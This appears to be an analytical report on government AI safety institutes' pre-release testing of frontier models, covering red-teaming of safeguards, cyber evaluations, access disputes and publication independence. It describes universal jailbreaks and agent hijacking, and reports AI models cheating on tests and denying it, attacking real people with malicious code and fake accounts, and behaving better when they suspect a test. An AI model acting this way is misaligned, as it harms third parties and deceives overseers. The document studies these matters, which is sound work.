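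- Testers found other universal jailbreaks that they had tailored to Anthropic's defences. Anthropic made specific changes to its filters.
- An automated system improved a weak attack until it became a universal jailbreak. In September 2025 Anthropic was still using this result to strengthen its safeguards.

The redesign is the most valuable of these changes because a patch for one jailbreak may do nothing against the next. A redesign is also hard to make in the last week before a launch. Both companies concluded that ongoing work finds more than a single evaluation does.

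This evidence comes mainly from the companies, which had good reason to present the work as a success, but the institutes confirmed parts of it. The British AI Security Institute wrote in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had given it the non-public tools and safeguard details it needed. NIST credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements".

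OpenAI also reported that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the testing, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off so many warnings while developing it that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account. Neither organization published measurements from before and after the fixes, so outsiders can't check how much the safeguards improved.

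### The cyber tests of 2026

UK AISI's best-known tests of 2026 measured what models could do. In April it published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking challenges. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025.

Those challenges test one skill at a time, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, which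 simulates an industrial control system, but The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos later completed it in three of ten attempts.

The institute limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker can already reach. The test ranges had no human defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute mentions that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gives no dates for its own work, so it is unclear whether this test came before the release.

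The timing is clearer for the next major result, which the AI Security Institute published on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates a company with stronger defences and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no deliberate weak route for a model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

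GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished but needed 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

It is unclear whether the GPT-6 Astra test took place before that model's release. The test of GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly came after OpenAI released the model in July, because the institute spent five months building Zero Energy and started no earlier than April.

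Twelve successes in 12 runs mean that the true success rate under these conditions is very probably above 78%, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. Four days of testing were therefore enough to demonstrate the ability. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are less conclusive, and the institute acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

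The conditions favoured the models in several ways. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect began with a foothold inside the company. The range was smaller than most corporate networks, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

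These conditions make the result limited evidence about attacks on real companies, but the three models can still be compared because they all faced the same range. The institute regards the result as a minimum for what the Astra models can do. It observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

### What changed after the tests

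Repairs to safeguards have the best documentation, with three public cases:

- UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards.
- CAISI's discovery of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.
- The work of both institutes on Anthropic's classifiers.

Each of the three projects involved several weaknesses, so there were more than three individual repairs, but nobody has published a total. The ChatGPT Agent repair came after release, while the other two projects ran both before and after release.

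GPT-6.2 Astra is not a clear fourth case, because no public source attributes its tighter safeguards to UK AISI. OpenAI told The Guardian that after UK AISI's test it launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access, according to Thesis9. But UK AISI ran its test with the safeguards off, so the test could not show where they were weak. OpenAI had also been strengthening them since before the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

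There is at most one public case of an institute's test informing a risk rating. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber ability as Critical on 17 November, after UK AISI's test runs had ended, and the institute later said that its results supported the rating. A model's cyber ability is rated Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this directly.

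OpenAI may well have seen the results before it decided on the rating, but its own tests gave it reason to expect the same answer. In August, it wrote that the forthcoming Astra's preliminary evaluation results were strong enough that it could not rule out a Critical rating. The British result is a valuable independent check on the company's judgement, even if it didn't change that judgement.

The Critical rating did not prevent a release either. OpenAI's policy of early 2025 restricted deployment by a model's rating after safeguards, whereas Zero Energy measured ability without them. So a model can be dangerous in the institute's test and still be released if the developer decides that its safeguards are good enough. The quality of the safeguards therefore matters more to a release decision, and Zero Energy did not address it.

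No delayed or refused release has a documented link to an institute's test. Three events in 2026 come close, and people could easily mistake them for examples.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, using what the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) calls "an infrequently used authority". Customers were already using the models, which Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) identifies as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later the administration approved a limited return for Mythos. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but no public evidence shows that its tests prompted the order.

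Later that month, two White House offices, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch, and mentioned no test by an institute. OpenAI's own tests had put the model below the company's Critical threshold, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on 26 June, followed by a wider release in July, so the request delayed most customers' access by a few weeks at most.

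In the third event, OpenAI said in August that it was delaying Astra because the model had shown critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This is good evidence that test results can delay a launch, but the tests were OpenAI's own preliminary evaluations, and the company later released the model.

No developer is publicly known to have withheld a frontier model from the market because of an institute's findings. Some launches may have been delayed without the public knowing. Most institute tests remain unpublished, including nearly all of CAISI's first 40 or so evaluations, and a developer that delayed a launch by a week to fix a problem a tester found would have little reason to announce it.

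## When access came late, in part or not at all

UK AISI can find weaknesses only in models that developers let it test, and several times since 2024 it has reportedly lacked access before release. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 without prior British testing. In 2025 Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without British testing, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had examined them. The public learned of these gaps mostly from unnamed insiders and journalists' questions.

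### Questions from developers in early 2024

In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the Financial Times reported that large AI companies were pressing UK AISI to clarify what its testers would do, how long the tests would take, and how the institute would give feedback if it found a risk.

These questions were reasonable, because a company planning a launch needs to know whether testing will take four days or four weeks. Officials had still been negotiating access terms with three of the companies in November, so there may have been no agreed document that answered the questions. The government told the Financial Times that it expected developers to act on any risks before launch, although they were not obliged to.

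### Politico's report of April 2024

Two months later Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given UK AISI access. Four people close to the matter told it that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not let the institute test them. Anthropic had already released Claude 3 without a test by the institute. According to the Center for AI Safety, only London-based Google DeepMind had given access before release.

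Jack Clark of Anthropic replied, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." He added that his company was working with the institute on how governments might do it. Clark did not dispute the claim about Claude 3, so his reply comes close to confirming it. His reply is also consistent with UK AISI's testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. Anthropic seems to have been willing in principle but slow to work out the details.

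Meta's objection was different. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's "principal relationship" was with the US AI Safety Institute. A developer can't give every interested government a month with each model, but the American and British governments had already agreed to collaborate on testing, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out, so one set of tests might have served both.

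Later American announcements also weaken Clegg's argument. Neither the one in August 2024 nor the one in May 2026 lists Meta among the developers with agreements. Meta may have given the American institute access without announcing it, but no public evidence shows that it replaced British testing with American testing.

Others at the companies worried that testing could leak their intellectual property or delay releases. This is the closest the 2024 reporting comes to describing plain unwillingness.

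Others repeated the story in a stronger form. Politico had written that OpenAI and Meta had not yet given access to their unreleased models. The Center for AI Safety then wrote in its newsletter that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had "all failed to share their models" before deployment. At the time of Politico's report, that was established only for Anthropic, since OpenAI and Meta still had a little time to give access before release.

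A commenter on an AI safety forum disputed the article, saying that people at UK AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called it very wrong and said that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models before release. According to the commenter, these people could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret.

This is second-hand evidence from unidentified people, and the commenter did not specify which models the companies had shared. It could still be true, since a developer could have been giving the institute an unreleased model in confidence while Politico's sources, who might not have known about it, described the situation as it was a month earlier. The comment does not undermine the claim about Claude 3, which Clark had the chance to correct. Politico was probably right about Anthropic and Meta, but its claim about OpenAI is harder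 to judge.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025

In 2025 Google DeepMind was the company that gave access late, though it had looked like the exception a year earlier. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental". It published a short model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later and, on 28 April, a fuller version that mentioned outside testers without naming them.

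In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. They complained mainly that Google had published its safety information late. They also objected that it had not disclosed whether government bodies had tested the model.

Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI was among those who had tested Gemini 2.5. It also confirmed that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it in March. Google's statement about testing was therefore true, but readers could have wrongly taken it to mean testing before release.

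The late access did not clearly break the Seoul text, which left the use of outside evaluations largely up to the companies. Google's silence is harder to defend, because the same text required openness about any government role. A clear answer came only after five months, an open letter and a journalist's question.

The "experimental" label is a weak excuse, if Google meant it as one. The public could use the model from 25 March, and someone looking for dangerous help would not care what Google called it. Google had given the institute access to earlier models, so it presumably knew how to arrange it. A hurried launch is a plausible explanation, but only a guess.

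### Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5.1

The dispute of 2026 began after two years of fairly regular cooperation between Anthropic and UK AISI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The accompanying *System Card* (2026) lists four sections on British testing in its contents, covering the model's hacking ability, the strength of its safeguards, its behaviour, and how far people could monitor its reasoning.

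UK AISI was still testing Mythos 5 in July, when its staff discovered that models had acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off.

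Anthropic released the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. They are the same model, but anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is only for approved organisations. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although it had given access to similar American organisations.

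In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) described this as the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing. That is wrong if the institute never saw Claude 3 before its launch, but this may well be the first such gap since regular testing began in June 2024.

Missing this model mattered because, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new pair, Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any model the company had released. In the company's own tests on known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. The June card had a section on outside testing of hacking ability, but the September card's table of contents lists no such section.

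Private firms did attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on this, and 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts. This work was useful, but it shows how well the public version is protected, not what someone could do with the model without its safeguards.

An ordinary customer account would not have filled the gap either. When Fable 5.1's filters detect a cyber request, they usually pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 therefore performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. If UK AISI had bought an account on launch day and run its hacking tests, it would mostly have measured Opus 4.8.

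The British institute also could not check before launch whether Anthropic had reduced the problem its testers had found. After the July incident, Anthropic tested its models in simulations and found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, according to Ticong. Anthropic warned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour.

The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", without addressing the missed test. Anthropic did not explain its decision or connect it with the July findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

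### The White House request

A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

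The American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official giving two further reasons: "Because they're American companies", and because this had been the policy with every new frontier model.

This makes some sense, because if a model can find flaws in government software, officials will want to fix them before more people have the model. But UK AISI is a government laboratory in an allied country, and its staff had been testing American models for two years. Letting it start at the same time would have added little risk, and it might have found something the Americans missed.

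Even if the Americans review a model first, the British may still be able to test it before release. If the Americans had finished two weeks before launch, UK AISI could have used those two weeks. But no publicly known arrangement reserves time for an ally, so a developer with a fixed launch date would probably have left no time for the British test.

Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet. Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, according to Stan. This is the best public evidence that the September gap was real, because he would know and had little reason to invent it.

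It is less clear which later models the request affected. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to these launches and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. But Kelly relied on Politico's report, and neither company answered when asked for confirmation. The institute may have missed all three models, but the evidence is much weaker than for Mythos 5.1.

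### Whether the request explains Mythos 5.1

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, citing the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as evidence. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) stated more definitely that a White House order in September had prompted Anthropic to restrict the model.

The dates don't quite fit this explanation. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so any British test before release would have taken place in August, and a request first made in September could not have prevented it. Officials must have told Anthropic something earlier if the explanation is right. That is possible, because the American official described the policy as a standing one.

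Two people told CNBC that by July the US government was deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes. The White House called the arrangement voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it wrote that only American organisations could use the model and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to add domestic and international partners. A company that needed the US government's agreement to add a foreign partner might well have thought that it also needed that agreement to give a foreign government access.

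Ticong raised a good objection to this. UK AISI was able to test Mythos 5, even though that model had also been restricted to selected American organisations. The difference may be that Anthropic was following new rules by the time it launched Mythos 5.1. Officials completed the American framework on 31 July, after the British tests in which the July incident occurred and a month before that launch. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and the rules are secret.

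The July incident could instead explain the lack of access. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after it, according to Ticong, and could reasonably have wanted UK AISI to secure its test environment before trying a stronger model. Less flatteringly, Anthropic may have wanted to avoid more bad publicity from the same testers. But a worry about cyber tests would not explain why the institute got no access at all, since Anthropic could have offered it access for biological or safeguards testing. An American instruction seems more likely to be the main cause, though both could have contributed.

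### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The change followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to Butcher's summary of the Telegraph article.

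Reports differ on how much choice the companies had. The Straits Times described a request, while Butcher described an order and a ban. No legal basis for a ban on sharing with Britain is publicly known, so "request" is the safer word. But after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June, a sensible company would have hesitated to refuse a request from the same administration.

Butcher also listed Google DeepMind among the developers whose models the institute could see again, although Politico had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic. The request may have been broader than Politico knew, or somebody may have been listing the main developers loosely.

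The reversal removed an obstacle but did not require any company to give access to a model. OpenAI gave access within about a month, letting UK AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra in the week before launch. The institute's results were the kind of early warning it had lost in September.

That test does not show whether Anthropic also resumed access. Each company decides for itself whether to give access and for how long, and permission from Washington is only one of the things it needs to consider. The published test of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days, so for that piece of work at least, the institute was again testing shortly before a launch.

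### Four causes

It matters why access failed, because each cause needs a different remedy.

Practical difficulty best explains the problem with access to Claude 3. Anthropic and the institute had not worked out how to carry out the testing, and the problem eased once they had. Standard terms, a named contact and an agreed timetable can prevent this kind of failure.

Meta's stated reason in 2024 was that it preferred one government's testers. Governments can solve this by sharing tests and results, so that the developer deals with one body. Before accepting this arrangement, a government should check that the preferred body has received the model.

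**Another government's instruction** probably caused the access problems with Mythos 5.1, and possibly those with the models launched on 22 September. Better terms with the developer would not have helped much, because the objection did not come from the developer. Only the British government could raise the matter with Washington, and the Telegraph's report suggests that doing so worked.

**Unwillingness** is the hardest cause to establish, because a company that doesn't want to be tested can usually cite one of the others. The anonymous complaints in 2024 about delays and leaks fall under this cause. The delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro might too, but Google did not explain it and did eventually share the model.

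| Model | Release date | UK AISI's access | Quality of the evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 (Anthropic) | March 2024 | None before release | Fairly good: a press report, which Clark did not dispute | Clark: testing is hard to implement |
| Next models from OpenAI and Meta | After Politico's report | None when Politico reported | Mixed: four unnamed sources, disputed by a forum commenter | Clegg: Meta deals mainly with the US institute |
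| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Only after release | Good: Google's own statement | Google: it kept its commitments |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | None before release | Good: press reports, then the institute's director | Anthropic gave no reason |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic); GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September 2026 | Unclear | Weak: inferred from the White House request | Neither company confirmed it |
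| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | Tested 10–13 November | Good: dated test and published results | OpenAI acknowledged the test |

### How outsiders can spot a missed test

Outsiders often don't know that a model exists before its launch, so they can't ask who has access to it. After the launch, they can't rely on the institute's publications to find out, because it publishes reports on only a few of its tests. British ministers also decline to give a running commentary on testing.

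A single system card that does not mention an institute proves little about whether the institute tested the model, even though system cards are the obvious place to look. In an invented example, a developer lets an institute test 90 of its 100 models and mentions the institute in the system cards for 80% of those 90. The cards then omit the institute for 18 models that it tested and 10 that it did not, so a model whose card omits the institute still has a 64% chance (18 out of 28) of having been tested. If the developer mentioned 95% of the tests, the chance would fall to about 31% (4.5 out of 14.5).

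Some system cards omit details of outside testing. Anthropic wrote in September that it could not fully describe two observations by outside testers without a third party's approval. METR, which had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days, also used a source that it could not disclose. Neither the June card nor the September one lists a section on American government testing in its contents, so a reader could not tell from the headings whether CAISI was among the American organisations that had early access to Mythos 5.1.

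A change between one card and the next is more informative. Anthropic devoted four sections to British testing in its June card and none in its September card, which covered a closely related model. That change would have justified asking Anthropic about it even if nobody had spoken to the Financial Times.

Dates also help, if they are the dates of the tests. UK AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model's release, and a reader who saw only the publication date might have assumed that the institute tested it late. The release date can also be ambiguous. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group in June 2026 and released it more widely in July, so a test between the two could reasonably count as either before or after release. It is better to ask when the testers received the model and when the first outside customer did.

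Official statements are useful only if they make clear whether the institute had access. The Cabinet Office's remark about close collaboration could have been true whether the institute had Mythos 5.1, had it only briefly, or didn't have it at all. De Zoete's acknowledgement and Google's answer to Time were much more useful because each addressed a particular model. Journalists and legislators are therefore more likely to learn something if they name the model and ask whether the institute had it before a given date.

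Partial access is even less visible, because officials and companies can truthfully say that testing took place. UK AISI had a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and received an unfinished version of o1. Outsiders know this only from research papers and technical reports, which few people read, and no minister had to explain either case.

An institute can make all this easier by asking for one more clause in its agreement, requiring the developer to state in every system card whether the institute had access before release, when access began, and which version and risks it covered. If there was no access, the card would say "no access". The model is public by then, so this would reveal very little that a competitor could use. If another government had asked the developer to withhold the model from the institute, the developer might not be free to explain why the test had not happened, but it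 could still report that it had not.

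## Whether dependence shapes what institutes test and publish

A developer that can refuse access may also be able to influence what an institute tests and publishes. No public evidence shows that either institute softened a finding to please a developer. UK AISI has published damaging results about named models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies have kept working with it. The US institute stopped publishing its research in 2026, but the known pressure on it came from the White House rather than from developers. Outsiders see only what the institutes decided to publish, so the public record doesn't rule out softening.

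### How a developer could influence a tester

Brundage and colleagues wrote that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. The terms are usually in individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. The paper is mostly about private assessors, but the institutes' memoranda are just as hard for the public to see.

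Dependence on developers could first affect which tests an institute chooses. An institute that expects a developer to resist tests of manipulation might propose only hacking and biology tests, so the developer would never have to refuse anything. The institute's own plans would be the best evidence of this. The AI Security Institute's advance plans include the headline claims it expects to make. If a plan included a test that the final report left out, someone should be able to explain why.

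Outsiders without those plans can compare what an institute tested on different developers' models. The 2024 joint tests covered Sonnet's safeguards but not o1's, though there is an innocent explanation, since o1's protections were unfinished. It would be more suspicious if an institute skipped the same test on one developer's models year after year.

Developers could also influence the report by commenting on a draft. They have good reasons to review one, because testers make mistakes and may reveal a trade secret without noticing. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. In practice, the two are hard to separate. A company that objects that the test conditions were unrealistic may be correcting a factual error, but if the testers accept the objection, they will also soften their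 conclusion.

Neither institute appears to have published a general rule on whether developers may read drafts, how long they get or whether they can insist on changes. METR was more open in its 2025 report on GPT-5, which disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Readers could then decide how far to trust the report. An institute could add a similar note to each report, with a list of the changes the developer requested. Without one, outsiders normally can't tell whether a report was softened, because only insiders can compare the first draft that contains results with the published version.

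### Names and unpublished findings

UK AISI has become more willing to name models. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), its first set of technical results, identified the models only by colours. Readers could learn that some well-known chatbots were easy to jailbreak, but not which ones. The institute has since named models in the titles of several reports.

AISI has named some developers' models more often than others'. In the list of posts on its website in late October 2026, every closed model named in a title or summary came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Microsoft appeared only as research partners, although Google had confirmed that AISI tested Gemini 2.5. The full posts may name other models, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have had the models most worth writing about. But the pattern would also fit if some developers had agreed to publication and others had not.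 An institute could settle the question by stating its rule for naming models.

Anonymity can have a legitimate purpose. UK AISI uses internal code names for each main company and each pre-release exercise so that a careless remark doesn't reveal an unannounced product. That reason no longer applies once the model is on sale. After that, the strongest evidence that dependence shapes what institutes publish would be a correlation between anonymity and bad results.

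The most serious possibility is that an institute keeps a bad finding private. Suppose an institute tests 40 models and finds serious problems in 20 of them. If it publishes 16 of the 20 clean results and only four of the 20 bad ones, 20% of the published reports will show serious problems, compared with 50% of the models tested. Readers would then greatly underestimate how common serious problems are, even if every report were accurate.

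Institutes have to keep some results secret. A description of a working jailbreak helps criminals until the developer has fixed the weakness, and some biological findings may be dangerous indefinitely. UK AISI withheld its biological results from both joint tests in 2024. It also wrote that year that it was still working out how to disclose findings related to national security to a developer. The institute might therefore keep some results even from the developer, which would not benefit the company.

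Security is a better reason for withholding a test's method than for hiding the fact that the test took place. A public register could list each model, the dates of testing and the risks covered, and mark which results the institute had withheld. Outsiders could then count the withheld results. At present they would learn of one only through a leak, a successful request for documents, or another tester finding a problem that the institute must have seen.

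### What UK AISI disclosed in 2026

UK AISI had published some unwelcome results before its best-known disclosure. In July 2026 it found that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked.

A few days later the institute had a more embarrassing result to report, because its own staff had made mistakes. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system, and staff traced it to Mythos 5's actions against real people. They contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute published an account on 4 August.

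AISI's *Incident Report* named both developers involved, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unauthorised actions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the rest. The institute was also open about its own part. Staff had allowed internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the model to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The institute admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

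Outside experts approved of the disclosure more than the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that disclosing the incident was right, but that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. "You just don't test without monitoring," said Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

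The August account is only moderate evidence of candour. The model had approached members of the public, and the institute had to notify GitHub, where much of this happened, so the story might have come out anyway. The institute also included several points that helped the developers, for example that the models were not on sale in the form it had tested and that there was no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Both points are relevant and may well be correct, but an outsider can't tell whether the companies asked for them.

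Anthropic's first public response emphasized testing methods. The company said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate increasingly capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It also promised to work with the institute while conducting its own investigation.

### Where the institute and Anthropic disagreed

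The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, and that this had affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic rated the case about as serious as another Mythos 5 incident it had disclosed in September. The company was therefore not trying to play down the institute's main finding.

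In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. In a simulation, they restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added facts showing that its target was a real person outside the test. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, although it usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

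They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and none of the other six in more than 8%. Among Anthropic's newer models, the rate was 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic and the institute disagreed about why the newer models behaved better. Anthropic suggested that improved alignment training, which is meant to make a model reliably act as intended, may have contributed. The institute would not credit training with the improvement, because the newer models were also much better at recognising when their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 had raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave as well in ordinary use.

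These positions are compatible, since Anthropic wrote only that training may have helped and the institute wrote only that it could not be confident. But Anthropic's explanation was more flattering to the company, and an institute anxious to please could have accepted it or left the question out. The institute instead published its doubts on the same day as Anthropic's account.

The institute still depended on Anthropic for information. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence about the causes was fairly indirect because they lacked details of how developers had trained the models. This dependence limited what the institute could conclude, though there is no sign that anyone asked it to soften its findings.

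The two organisations shared findings as they worked. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. The institute was also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. This is a useful protection because METR can check the institute's account against the evidence, including parts that outsiders can't see.

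### Whether candour cost the institute access

The missed test reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) came roughly a month after the August account. Retaliation is possible, but the White House's request seems a more likely cause. By October the institute was running Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with their cyber filters off and their full written reasoning visible. Ordinary customers do not get that, so Anthropic had evidently not ended the institute's access.

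Testers may become more cautious even if nobody is punishing them. Staff who lose early access to a model a month after embarrassing its developer could reasonably wonder whether the two events were connected. Detecting this caution would require meeting minutes, emails or candid interviews with former staff, none of which are public.

OpenAI provides a clearer example of an institute publishing unfavourable findings without an obvious penalty. UK AISI examined GPT-6 Astra before its release and published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) on 28 September. It found that the model carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before that model's release.

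This is better evidence of independence than the July incident. The whole test was simulated and no member of the public was affected, so the institute could probably have kept quiet without anyone noticing.

In both cases, however, the institute tested the models with their cyber filters off, so the companies could reply that customers were getting something safer. A report that the filters on a popular product were failing would do more commercial damage. The public learned about most of the institute's work on such failures in 2025 from the companies' own accounts, after they had fixed the problems. That may be responsible disclosure, but it leaves little evidence of whether the institute would publish such a damaging finding itself.

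### Reports on Chinese models

One way to look for the effect of dependence is to compare reports on models that institutes needed a developer's permission to test with reports on models they could test without it. Chinese models with published weights seem ideal for the second group, because their developers cannot withdraw access if they dislike the result.

The American reports on Chinese models are blunt. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and NIST titled its announcement of the results *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to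 follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the findings showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

In 2024, NIST described the joint tests of Sonnet and o1 in much more neutral language, even though most publicly available jailbreaks worked on Sonnet. A critic could conclude that the American institute speaks freely only when it doesn't need anyone's permission.

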